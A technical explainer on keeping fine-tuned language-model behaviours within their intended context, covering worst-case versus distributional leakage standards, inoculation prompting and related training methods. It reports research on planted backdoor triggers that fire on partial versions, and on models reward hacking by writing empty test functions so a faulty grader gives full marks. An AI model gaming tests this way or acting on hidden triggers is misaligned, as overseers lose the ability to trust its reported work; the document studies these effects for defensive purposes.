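# Worst-case and distributional standards for keeping a trained AI behaviour within its intended context

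## What it means to confine a trained behaviour, and two standards for it

Developers shape what a language model writes by training it on examples, and they often want a behaviour to appear in some situations but not in others. A company may want its chatbot to talk like a pirate inside a children's game and like a plain assistant everywhere else. Safety researchers may build a model that lies whenever a code word is present, to test a lie detector on it. A model deliberately given a known behaviour for study is called a research organism or, more commonly, a model organism. Confining a trained behaviour means keeping it within its intended context, the set of inputs on which the developers want it to appear. Leakage is the behaviour's appearance on any other input.

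A developer who says that a behaviour stays in its context can mean two different things. Under the worst-case standard, no input outside the context may trigger the behaviour. Under the distributional standard, the behaviour may occur outside the context, but only at a low rate on the inputs the model is likely to receive. Computer scientists have long judged algorithms in both ways. According to the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020), one benefit of a good worst-case guarantee is that users don't need to understand which inputs matter in their own application. An average-case analysis requires someone to supply a probability distribution over inputs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued for worst-case guarantees where a single failure could be catastrophic. But for many everyday products, a low average failure rate may be enough.

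### French in capital letters

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues use a harmless example to explain a training method in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. A developer has a set of helpful answers in French, all in capital letters, and wants a model that answers in French but uses capitals only when told to. The obvious step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the answer it should get. Every answer in this data is both in French and in capitals, so the model will probably pick up both as habits.

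The developer can separate them with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's role or instructions. During training, the developer pairs each capitalised answer with the system prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS". This is an inoculation prompt, a training-time instruction that requests the unwanted trait. The developer hopes the model will tie the trait to the instruction and drop it when the instruction is gone. If the training works, the instruction has become a trigger, which is any feature of an input that switches the behaviour on, whether or not anyone intended it to. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which deals with triggers that attackers plant, describes the result as a conditional instruction the model has learned: on seeing this phrase, do that.

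Capitalised answers alone don't teach a model where to leave capitals out. Negative examples do this by showing ordinary behaviour outside the intended context. Here, they are French answers in ordinary type under system prompts such as "Please act as a supportive assistant" or an unrelated fact about snow leopards. Some negative examples are near-misses, inputs that resemble the intended context but lie outside it. "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" is a near-miss because it is also an instruction about letter case but asks for the opposite.

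A model might also write in capitals because of a persona, a character or style that it adopts under certain prompts. If the system prompt is about a town crier, for example, the model may well start writing in capitals. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that fine-tuning can create "conditional personas", giving one model entirely different characters depending on small, seemingly innocent cues in the prompt. Whether the town crier's capitals count as leakage depends on what the developer meant by "when told to".

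### The two standards as formulas

Let $x$ stand for everything the model reads before it answers, system prompt included. A model normally samples its answer, choosing each next word at random according to probabilities that it computes, so the same $x$ can produce capitals on one occasion and ordinary type on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour the elicitation probability of $x$:

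$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}\left[B(o) = 1\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to $x$, and $B(o)$ equals 1 when the answer $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Someone has to write the rule $B$, which is easy for capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compute the share of letters that are uppercase, and a cut-off at, say, 90% would turn that share into a yes or no, so that a lone acronym would not count. For a trait like flattery, another language model usually judges whether an answer shows it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for bounding such probabilities, point out that every evaluation fixes such a rule and that any guarantee holds only for that rule.

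Write $C$ for the intended context. The worst-case standard with threshold $t$ is

$$\max_{x \notin C} \; p(x) \le t$$

and the distributional standard with rate $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[p(x)\right] = \sum_{x \notin C} D(x)\,p(x) \le e$$

where $D$ is a named distribution over inputs outside $C$, and $D(x)$ is the share of those inputs that are exactly $x$. The maximum exists, because a model reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. But the set it ranges over is enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens there are $10^{5000}$ different inputs of a thousand tokens, which is why testers can estimate the average from a sample and cannot find the maximum by trying everything.

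If both standards use the same threshold $t$, the worst-case one is stronger. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if $p(x) \le t$ for every outside input, the average is at most $t$ under any $D$. But an average of at most $t$ under a single $D$ spread over many inputs does not guarantee that $p(x) \le t$ for each of them. That guarantee requires the average to be at most $t$ under every possible $D$, including those that put all their weight on one input, where the average equals that input's $p(x)$.

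Suppose that, outside the intended context, the model writes in capitals if and only if the prompt contains one odd phrase, and that this phrase occurs in one in ten million prompts under $D$. The average probability of capitals is then $10^{-7}$, and the maximum is 1. The model meets a distributional limit of one in a million but fails every worst-case threshold below 1.

A model might instead answer in capitals 1% of the time on every outside input, so that its average and maximum rates are both 1%. It passes a worst-case threshold of 5% and fails a distributional limit of 0.1%. When the worst-case threshold is higher than the distributional limit, then, a model can pass either standard and fail the other. The threshold will often be higher in practice, because people tolerate a higher chance of the behaviour on one strange input than across all their traffic. Over ten million prompts,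 the model triggered by the odd phrase gives about one answer in capitals and the model with the uniform 1% rate gives about 100,000, which is plainly the greater nuisance. If the behaviour were handing over customers' passwords, a phrase that works every time might worry a company more, because anyone who learned it could repeat it at will.

### Why "never" needs a threshold

A worst-case standard that sets $t$ at zero is close to impossible to meet for a model that samples its answers. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every answer, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

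Training adds to this. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the training penalty for a word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability nears zero. A model that ruled words out would incur huge penalties whenever one of them appeared, so training tends to leave a little probability on every word. Hewitt et al. describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one.

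Small chances at the start of an answer can also matter more than they seem to. Suppose the first French word comes out in capitals once in 10,000 answers. More capitals are then a natural continuation. If the model continues in capitals half the time, $p(x)$ is 1 in 20,000, far higher than it would be if each word were capitalised independently.

Many systems are exceptions because they truncate the distribution they sample from. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely words at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words that together cover a share $p$ of the probability. All other words get a probability of exactly zero, so $p(x)$ can be 0 for some inputs. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a text begins with "Donald" and GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 allows no other word. But this zero comes from the sampling setting,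 and anyone who can change that setting can restore the small probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, makes every $p(x)$ either 0 or 1, so any threshold below 1 is equivalent to requiring zero.

The best evidence on how often apparently well-behaved models still misbehave concerns refusals, not confined behaviours. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one greedy answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are small models, and larger ones may have a lower probability of such rare failures. But *Evaluating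 Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure probabilities above zero for all the models it covers, even with fixed prompts and cautious sampling settings.

So a usable worst-case claim must specify a positive $t$. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly fix a risk threshold for single prompts and call a prompt safe when the probability of an acceptable answer reaches it. The right size of $t$ depends on how often someone can send the same input. If $p(x)$ is 0.001, a person who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

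### Standards in between

A single average and a single maximum are the two ends of a range. An average says rather little about how leakage spreads over inputs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this with a short construction: put a value just above some level on a small share of cases and zero on the rest, and the mean stays low. In terms of $p(x)$, an average of 1% is compatible with nearly one input in ten having an elicitation probability above 10%. (It cannot be more than one in ten, or the average would exceed 1%.)

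One remedy is to limit a high quantile of $p(x)$. Choose a small share $\rho$ of inputs to ignore, and require that $p(x)$ stay at or below $t$ on the rest:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[p(x) > t\right] \le \rho$$

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) study the smallest level that satisfies such a condition, which they call the $\rho$-essential supremum. It falls as $\rho$ grows and never exceeds the true maximum. Even at $\rho = 0$ it can lie below the maximum, because inputs that $D$ never produces don't affect it. Entesari and Fazlyab impose a condition of the same form, known in operations research as a chance constraint, during fine-tuning. They limit the rise in a model's loss on safety examples, and in their main experiments they tolerate a rise above 0.1 on 5% of examples.

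The argument for ignoring a small share of inputs is that guarding against them may cause most of the loss in performance. Robey and colleagues study image classifiers, where training against the worst possible distortion of each picture lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. They argue that a few rare distortions cause a disproportionate part of that loss. However, a share that is negligible under $D$ can contain exactly the input that somebody is looking for.

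Another standard takes the deployment's size into account and limits the worst of $n$ drawn inputs. Jones and colleagues call the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ inputs from $D$ the worst-query risk. It varies from draw to draw, so a claim about it is a claim about chances. If $F(t)$ is the share of inputs with $p(x) \le t$, then all $n$ independent draws stay at or below $t$ with probability $F(t)^n$, and, as Angell and colleagues write it,

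$$\Pr\left[\max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i) > t\right] = 1 - F(t)^n$$

With $n = 1$, this is the quantile condition. As $n$ grows, it approaches the worst-case standard, restricted to inputs that $D$ can produce.

A developer may also doubt $D$ itself. Next year's users may differ from this year's, and the answer to that is to limit the worst average over a family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions:

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[p(x)\right] \le e$$

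A family with one member gives the distributional standard, and the family of all distributions outside $C$ gives the worst-case one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable from a starting distribution by moving probability between inputs a limited average distance. The ball includes inputs that the starting distribution never produced, which families that only reweight known inputs leave out. Sinha and colleagues work with numerical data such as images, which have a natural measure of distance. Prompts have no agreed measure, so a list of plausible user groups is probably an easier family to defend for them.

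The two invented models described earlier have very different results on this range. The table is for the case where the odd phrase makes up one input in ten million under $D$.

| Quantity under limit | Capitals always after one odd phrase | Capitals 1% of the time everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average over $D$ | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |
| 99.9th percentile of $p(x)$ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Largest $p(x)$ among 1,000 drawn inputs | 0, in 99.99% of draws | 0.01 |
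| Largest $p(x)$ among 30 million drawn inputs | 1, in about 95% of draws | 0.01 |
| Worst average if the phrase may become 1,000 times as common | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of standard makes no difference for the uniform leak, where only the number matters, but it almost entirely determines the result for the odd phrase. The quantile changes especially abruptly, staying at 0 while the ignored share is larger than one in ten million and jumping to 1 as soon as that share is smaller.

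### Where the context ends

These formulas all refer to inputs outside $C$, but none of them defines $C$. A developer could test first and then define $C$ to include every input that produced capitals, which would make the worst-case claim true by construction but worthless.

Any paraphrase raises a subtler version of this problem. Suppose the exact instruction yields capitals in 98% of answers, the request "Please type in uppercase" yields them in 80%, and every other input yields them in less than 0.1%. The model meets a worst-case threshold of 1% if paraphrases count as inside the context. If only the exact wording counts, the same model fails, because its highest rate outside the context is 80%. The distributional figure changes less. If one outside input in a thousand is such a paraphrase, it adds 0.08 percentage points to the average, which is most of a 0.1% limit but a negligible part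 of a 5% limit.

A context's boundary can be defined by wording or by meaning, and the two can give different results. One of the negative prompts in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' training set tells the model to reject an instruction and then quotes the capital-letters instruction word for word. A rule that searches for the string would put this prompt inside the context, although a rule based on meaning would exclude it. The string rule is easy to check by machine but gives an unwanted result here. The meaning rule needs a judge, who will sometimes be wrong.

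Dymkiewicz and colleagues use a prompt's meaning to decide whether it falls within the intended context. They test each model under sixteen conditions, and their leakage score covers negations of the instruction, prompts that share its keywords, structure or subject area, irrelevant prompts, and no system prompt at all. The score excludes the original instruction and two paraphrases that request the trait, which fits their aim of confining the trait to prompts that directly ask for it. They also describe a stricter arrangement in which the trait should appear only when a password accompanies the instruction, so the same instruction without the password falls outside the context. Whether a paraphrase counts as inside therefore depends on the purpose of the confinement. Where the purpose doesn't settle the question, a developer can define a third set of inputs, on which capitals are neither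 required nor forbidden, and exclude it from the score. The claim covers fewer inputs as this set grows.

These borderline inputs matter because training often doesn't produce sharp boundaries. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a planted trigger can still set off the behaviour at high rates, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their names, using the special answer format from the biographical examples. The models almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name in up to 90% of answers from some training runs and in none from others.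 Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced it at substantial rates. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very close variants had this effect. Much of the leakage can therefore come from near-misses, and two developers who classify those inputs differently may report very different numbers for the same model.

Some inputs would make any model write in capitals. A user who asks for the text of a French stop sign, for example, should get capitals with or without the training. Dubiński and colleagues dealt with this problem in another experiment, on models trained to write insecure code. They ran the same system prompts on the original model and on one trained on secure code, and attributed to the insecure-code training only the behaviour that neither of these models showed. Entesari and Fazlyab likewise measure change from a reference model,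 to separate the damage caused by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the example. A developer can treat the stop sign request as part of the intended context or as an outside input, but has to say which before anyone runs the test. If it is an outside input, only the rise over the original model's $p(x)$ counts as leakage.

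## Training a behaviour to stay in its context

A developer who fine-tunes a model only on examples of a behaviour leaves open where the behaviour should stop. To see why, split the input $x$ into a system prompt $s$ and a user's request $q$. Fine-tuning under one fixed prompt minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid s, q)\right]$$

where $y$ is the answer in the training data and $f_\theta(y \mid s, q)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. No other system prompt appears in the formula. A model that writes in capitals only when told to and a model that always writes in capitals can therefore have the same loss, and the examples give no reason to prefer the first.

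Inoculation prompts leave this gap too if every example has the same one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues put the same instruction to write in capitals on all their French examples, 95% of which were in capitals. The trained model wrote about 12% of its letters as capitals under the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which would look like a success if no other prompt were tested. Across a wider set of prompts that didn't ask for capitals, the figure was 31%. The model also scored only 53 out of 100 for French under the plain prompt, against 67 for a model trained only on French in ordinary type, because none of its training examples showed French without the instruction.

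Negative examples add the missing terms to the loss. Once the data includes French in ordinary type under other prompts, a model that always writes in capitals has a high loss on those examples. But negative examples directly constrain the model only on the prompts they contain, so their value depends on how well the model generalises from them to prompts outside the training data.

### Why a narrow change spreads

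Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, give a geometric explanation of why fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's output elsewhere. It's easiest to follow in a linear model, whose output for an input vector $a$ is $\theta \cdot a$. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the output for $a$ by $r$. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction of $a$, by $r\,a/\|a\|^2$, so the output for any other input $b$ changes by

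$$r\,\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|^2}$$

This is zero only when $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters takes the place of the input vector. Two prompts can have overlapping gradients even when a person would see no connection between them, and then training on one changes the answers to the other.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound for networks that fine-tune on few examples with a squared-error loss and whose parameters move only a little. Leaving out constants, it is

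$$\text{mean squared change elsewhere} \;\gtrsim\; \gamma^2 \times \text{mean squared change on the training examples}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the directions that training uses also affect the other inputs. In their experiments, a penalty on moving the parameters did reduce the movement, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. Distance between inputs didn't protect them either. When the researchers spread the test inputs farther from the training inputs, spillover grew.

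So a low learning rate or a small update is not enough to keep a behaviour in its intended context, at least in this setting. The experiments used linear models and very small networks, and the bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues say confirming the explanation in real language models will take further study.

The linear model also shows the effect of a negative example. Let $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If the output for $a$ must rise by $r$ while the output for $b$ stays the same, the smallest change to the parameters has length $r/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is about $1.15r$ when $c = 0.5$ and $7.1r$ when $c = 0.99$. Training can therefore separate a trigger from a near-miss, but the parameters have to move more when the two are closer, and that movement may alter the output for a third input that no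 example covers.

### Stratified Inoculation Prompting

In August 2026, Dymkiewicz and colleagues published Stratified Inoculation Prompting, a three-step method for getting the necessary contrast from very little clean data. They assume that most of the developer's examples are contaminated, meaning that they show both the wanted and the unwanted trait, and that a few are safe, showing only the wanted one.

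First, a classifier sorts the examples into two groups. Those it labels with high confidence as free of the unwanted trait go into the safe group, and the rest, including any doubtful ones, go into the contaminated group.

Next, the contaminated examples all get the inoculation prompt as their system prompt. The safe ones get control prompts, which don't ask for the unwanted trait. These come in equal shares of four kinds: neutral descriptions of an assistant, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and an order to reject the inoculation prompt, which it quotes. The first two kinds show the model that it should answer in French in ordinary circumstances. The other two show it that it should not use capitals even when the prompt is close to the instruction that triggers them.

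Finally, the safe examples are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training data. Of the 5,000 training examples, 3,750 are contaminated and 1,250 are safe. Only 250 of the safe examples are distinct, so each appears five times, and its copies can have different control prompts.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues published a fuller paper in September, covering six pairs of traits and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For example, one model was meant to learn technical vocabulary from reckless financial advice without learning the recklessness. The researchers scored the strength of the unwanted trait from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores over six families of system prompts that didn't request it. The table compares the method with ordinary inoculation and with training on 5,000 clean answers, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

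| Unwanted trait | Same inoculation prompt on every example | Stratified Inoculation Prompting | Clean answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The method beat ordinary inoculation in all six cases. The August post, which covered five of them, had reported that the method reduced leakage to the level of clean-only training. In the September results, however, leakage was clearly above that level in four cases, and for financial advice it was about seven times as high. In all three harmful-advice cases, the worst family of prompts was near-misses with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial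 advice" in place of "You give reckless financial advice".

The argument for keeping the contaminated examples and using Stratified Inoculation Prompting is mostly that this preserves the wanted trait and usable answers. When the researchers put all six cases on a common scale, a model trained once on the 250 safe examples alone leaked about as much as one trained with the full method. But it gained only 56% as much of the wanted trait as a model trained on 5,000 clean answers, compared with 97% for the stratified method. Repeating the 250 examples about twenty times each raised this to 91% and cut leakage to less than half that of the stratified method, but 287 of 600 answers in the financial case were then too garbled to score. Clean data is better if the developer can get enough of it and leakage is all that matters.

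#### Which prompts go on the safe examples

The method changes both the prompts on the safe examples and how often they appear, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They first kept the examples and their frequency fixed and varied only the prompts. Replacing the inoculation prompt on the safe examples with one neutral prompt strengthened the wanted trait and modestly reduced average leakage. Using the four kinds of control prompt reduced leakage further and kept the gain in the wanted trait. For poetic style, however, the single neutral prompt led to more leakage than putting the inoculation prompt on every example.

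Ordinary inoculation improved when they gave it the same repeated examples, but the stratified version still leaked less and kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition also partly made up for a shortage of data. Repeating a 5% pool of safe examples until it filled 25% of the training positions gave about the same leakage as having 25% or even 50% distinct safe examples.

The most encouraging result comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who found that varied control prompts reduced leakage about as much on kinds of prompt left out of training as on new prompts of the kinds used in training. The omitted kinds included prompts that share a keyword with the instruction but are about something else. The models had evidently learned something more general than a list of prompts on which to behave normally.

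The leakage score still estimates an average over a distribution that the testers built themselves. They chose the six families, gave them equal weight and sampled one answer for each combination of request and prompt. The score can support a distributional claim if the developer can argue that real inputs resemble the test prompts. It doesn't bound the maximum leakage, and the September paper acknowledges that other kinds of prompt may bring out the trait and that nobody searched for them.

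Training can also confine a behaviour too narrowly. In the French case, the capitals score was 91 with the exact inoculation prompt but only 14 with other direct requests for capitals. This is a failure if the developer counts paraphrases as part of the intended context, but the leakage score doesn't measure it.

#### Sorting errors and dilution

Real classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers deliberately swapped some answers between the groups to test the effect of each kind of mistake. Putting contaminated answers under control prompts quickly increased leakage, since the model then saw the unwanted trait exactly where it was supposed to be absent. Putting safe answers under the inoculation prompt had little effect on leakage, even though it changed more of the data. At a 10% error rate, it changed 375 training positions, compared with 125 for the first kind of mistake.

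This is why doubtful examples go to the inoculated group. But the errors in the experiment were random, and a real classifier's errors probably wouldn't be. If it consistently missed subtle flattery, the model would learn from the safe group that subtle flattery is normal.

The harmless mistake can be useful. In what Dymkiewicz and colleagues call dilution, the developer deliberately pairs the inoculation prompt with some safe answers, so that the prompt becomes a less reliable trigger. When they replaced up to half of the contaminated answers with safe ones, the unwanted trait under the inoculation prompt fell roughly in proportion, while average leakage under other prompts stayed low. So dilution lowers $p(x)$ mainly on inputs that request the trait. It suits a developer who never wanted the trait and used the inoculation prompt only to get through training, but it would be counterproductive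 for one who wants capitals on request. A determined user can still repeat the request until the trait appears, which the researchers' password arrangement is meant to prevent.

Confining a harmful trait may also limit its wider effects. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When training with bad financial advice, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found harmful answers in 28.5% of coherent responses after ordinary inoculation and 12.6% after stratified inoculation. With bad medical advice, the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.6%. They measured these rates only under the plain helpful-assistant prompt.

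### Distance from the default persona

When a model is trained only on positive examples, some behaviours stay close to their training prompt and others spread almost everywhere. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which will happen. They propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when nobody gives it other instructions, and that this persona influences its answers under every other prompt. If so, training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default would change this shared part and the behaviour would spread widely, while training under a more unusual persona would have a more local effect.

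They call the quantity they want to predict narrowness. For a model trained under prompt $s$, let $B(s')$ be the average rate of the behaviour under a test prompt $s'$. Then

$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s')$$

where $S$ is the set of other test prompts, without any that ask for the behaviour. In terms of elicitation probabilities, this is the average of $p(x)$ under the training prompt minus the average under the others. Narrowness should not be read on its own. Rates of 60% inside and 4% outside give the same value as 96% and 40%, though the second model leaks ten times as much.

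Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins (a habit OpenAI had seen spread from one of its personas), reasoning more briefly, agreeing with users' wrong sums, and reward hacking, which here means passing a coding task's visible tests without solving the task. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default one. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and calculated the cosine distance between this average and the one for the default prompt.

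Training prompts farther from the default gave narrower behaviours. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distance is therefore useful for choosing between training prompts, and the result suggests that "You are a helpful assistant" is a poor training prompt for a behaviour that should appear only under that prompt. But the correlations leave a lot of variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues advise against using the distance to estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

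They also changed the distance to see whether the spread would change too. In one experiment, they first trained the model to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default. When they then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried.

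In the controls, training an unrelated persona to imitate a third one barely changed the mentor prompt's distance from the default, but narrowness fell from 26.0 to 16.9 for sycophancy and rose from 18.5 to 26.0 for reward hacking. So some of the effect may come from extra training of any kind. Either way, earlier training can change how well a later behaviour stays in its context, so a developer can't assume that a recipe tested on one version of a model will confine the behaviour equally well on the next.

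### Holding the default in place

If spread happens through the default persona, a developer could try to keep that persona fixed during training. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_q\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, q)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, q)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $s_0$ is the default prompt, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new distribution of answers differs from the old one. The penalty is zero if the model still answers exactly as before under the default prompt. The original model's answers are, in effect, the negative examples. A simpler variant samples these answers and mixes them into the training data, and it worked about as well.

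They tested this regulariser on triggers by training Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice after one of four system prompts: a code string, a future date, a rare persona or a session number. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance. Mean narrowness was 19.9 points without the regulariser, and between 56.6 and 65.4 points for the four triggers with it. The rate of misaligned answers without the trigger fell from 28–49% to 2–5%, while the rate with the trigger hardly changed on average.

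Those low figures come from only five prompts without the trigger: the default, a generic assistant prompt and three personas. None contains a near-miss, such as a different date or a session number with one digit changed. Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, which suggests that the leakage would be on prompts like these. The penalty also worked less well when Llama learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt. It cut the rate of hacking under other prompts from 87% to 24.5%, which is a large improvement but would fail most distributional limits.

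Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, even when it tested nothing. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt forbidding reward hacking didn't stop it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, and the model kept most of its gain in solving problems. With inoculation prompting, the rate was 23% to 45%.

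Cheating also disappeared under the prompt used in training, so this is not really a case of a behaviour staying in its context. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating so rare that the reward had little to reinforce. That is a better result for a developer who never wanted the behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether the same penalty could confine a wanted behaviour to its context.

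The figure "at most 0.2% under every evaluated prompt" covers only four system prompts, and the rate for each is an average over a test set of programming problems, so it is not a worst-case result. Under a fifth prompt, which explained the loophole and invited the model to use it, the model still cheated in 7.6% of its answers at the lowest penalty weight, and the rate fell as the weight rose.

### Refusing everything outside a task

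Developers sometimes want to confine a model to answering certain kinds of request. For example, a company may want a shopping assistant to help with purchases but turn down requests for code or poetry. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, and they tested several methods for it on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The simplest method was a system prompt telling the model to refuse everything outside its task, and all the other methods kept this prompt. Supervised fine-tuning added examples of good answers to accepted tasks and of the reply "I cannot answer that" to others. Direct preference optimisation trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. A probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, determined whether the model was allowed to answer. The last method, Circuit Breakers, left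 the model's internal representations of accepted requests where they were and pushed those of rejected requests at right angles to their original direction, so that the model could no longer answer them properly.

In one test, Mistral-7B had to accept six categories of language task, such as summarising and detecting toxic comments, and reject mathematics and program execution. The researchers then measured refusals on the rejected categories and on categories absent from training.

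| Method | Wrongly refused, accepted tasks | Refused, categories rejected in training | Refused, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

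The fine-tuned model had a leakage rate of 5% on the categories it was trained on but 72% on unseen categories, which was worse than with the system prompt alone. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming, the only subjects in its negative examples. The probe generalised best but also rejected nearly one in five legitimate requests.

In another experiment, Yunis and colleagues made the negative examples more varied by increasing the number of rejected categories, and fine-tuning became much better at refusing unseen ones. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128. This fits the results for Stratified Inoculation Prompting, where 250 safe examples had a large effect under varied prompts. A developer with a limited budget should probably add new kinds of negative example before collecting more of the same kind.

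Circuit Breakers did relatively well when the negative examples had little variety, and it held up better against adversarial prompts. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference optimisation alter the model's representations only near the end of the prompt, while Circuit Breakers alters them throughout, which may explain the difference. But a small change in the number of training steps can greatly affect Circuit Breakers' results, and the best layers to modify differ between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied negative examples are hard to get.

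## Measuring leakage on realistic inputs

The leakage figures for these training methods are averages over test prompts that researchers wrote. A developer who wants to claim that a behaviour rarely leaks in use needs to measure leakage on inputs from real users. To do this, the developer defines a distribution $D$ of inputs outside the intended context, samples from it, divides the sample into groups, scores the answers, and calculates from the scores how high the leakage rate could be.

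### Choosing and sampling the inputs

The best source of inputs is usually a record of what people have sent to a similar product. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Other language models then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their forecasts were.

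OpenAI also has sets of challenging prompts, selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the realistic random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the challenging prompts only 7 times. Hard cases can show that a model is able to fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in use.

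To measure leakage, a developer would also have to remove the inputs that fall inside the intended context, using a definition fixed before the test. The description of $D$ should list everything else the sample leaves out. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and people who hadn't agreed to the use of their data, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. A developer with no records can start with a small pilot or a public collection. The researchers' forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

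The next decision is how many answers to sample for each input. If a developer can afford $T$ answers in total and takes $m$ of them per input, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)(1-p(x))\right] + m\,\mathrm{Var}\left[p(x)\right]\Big)$$

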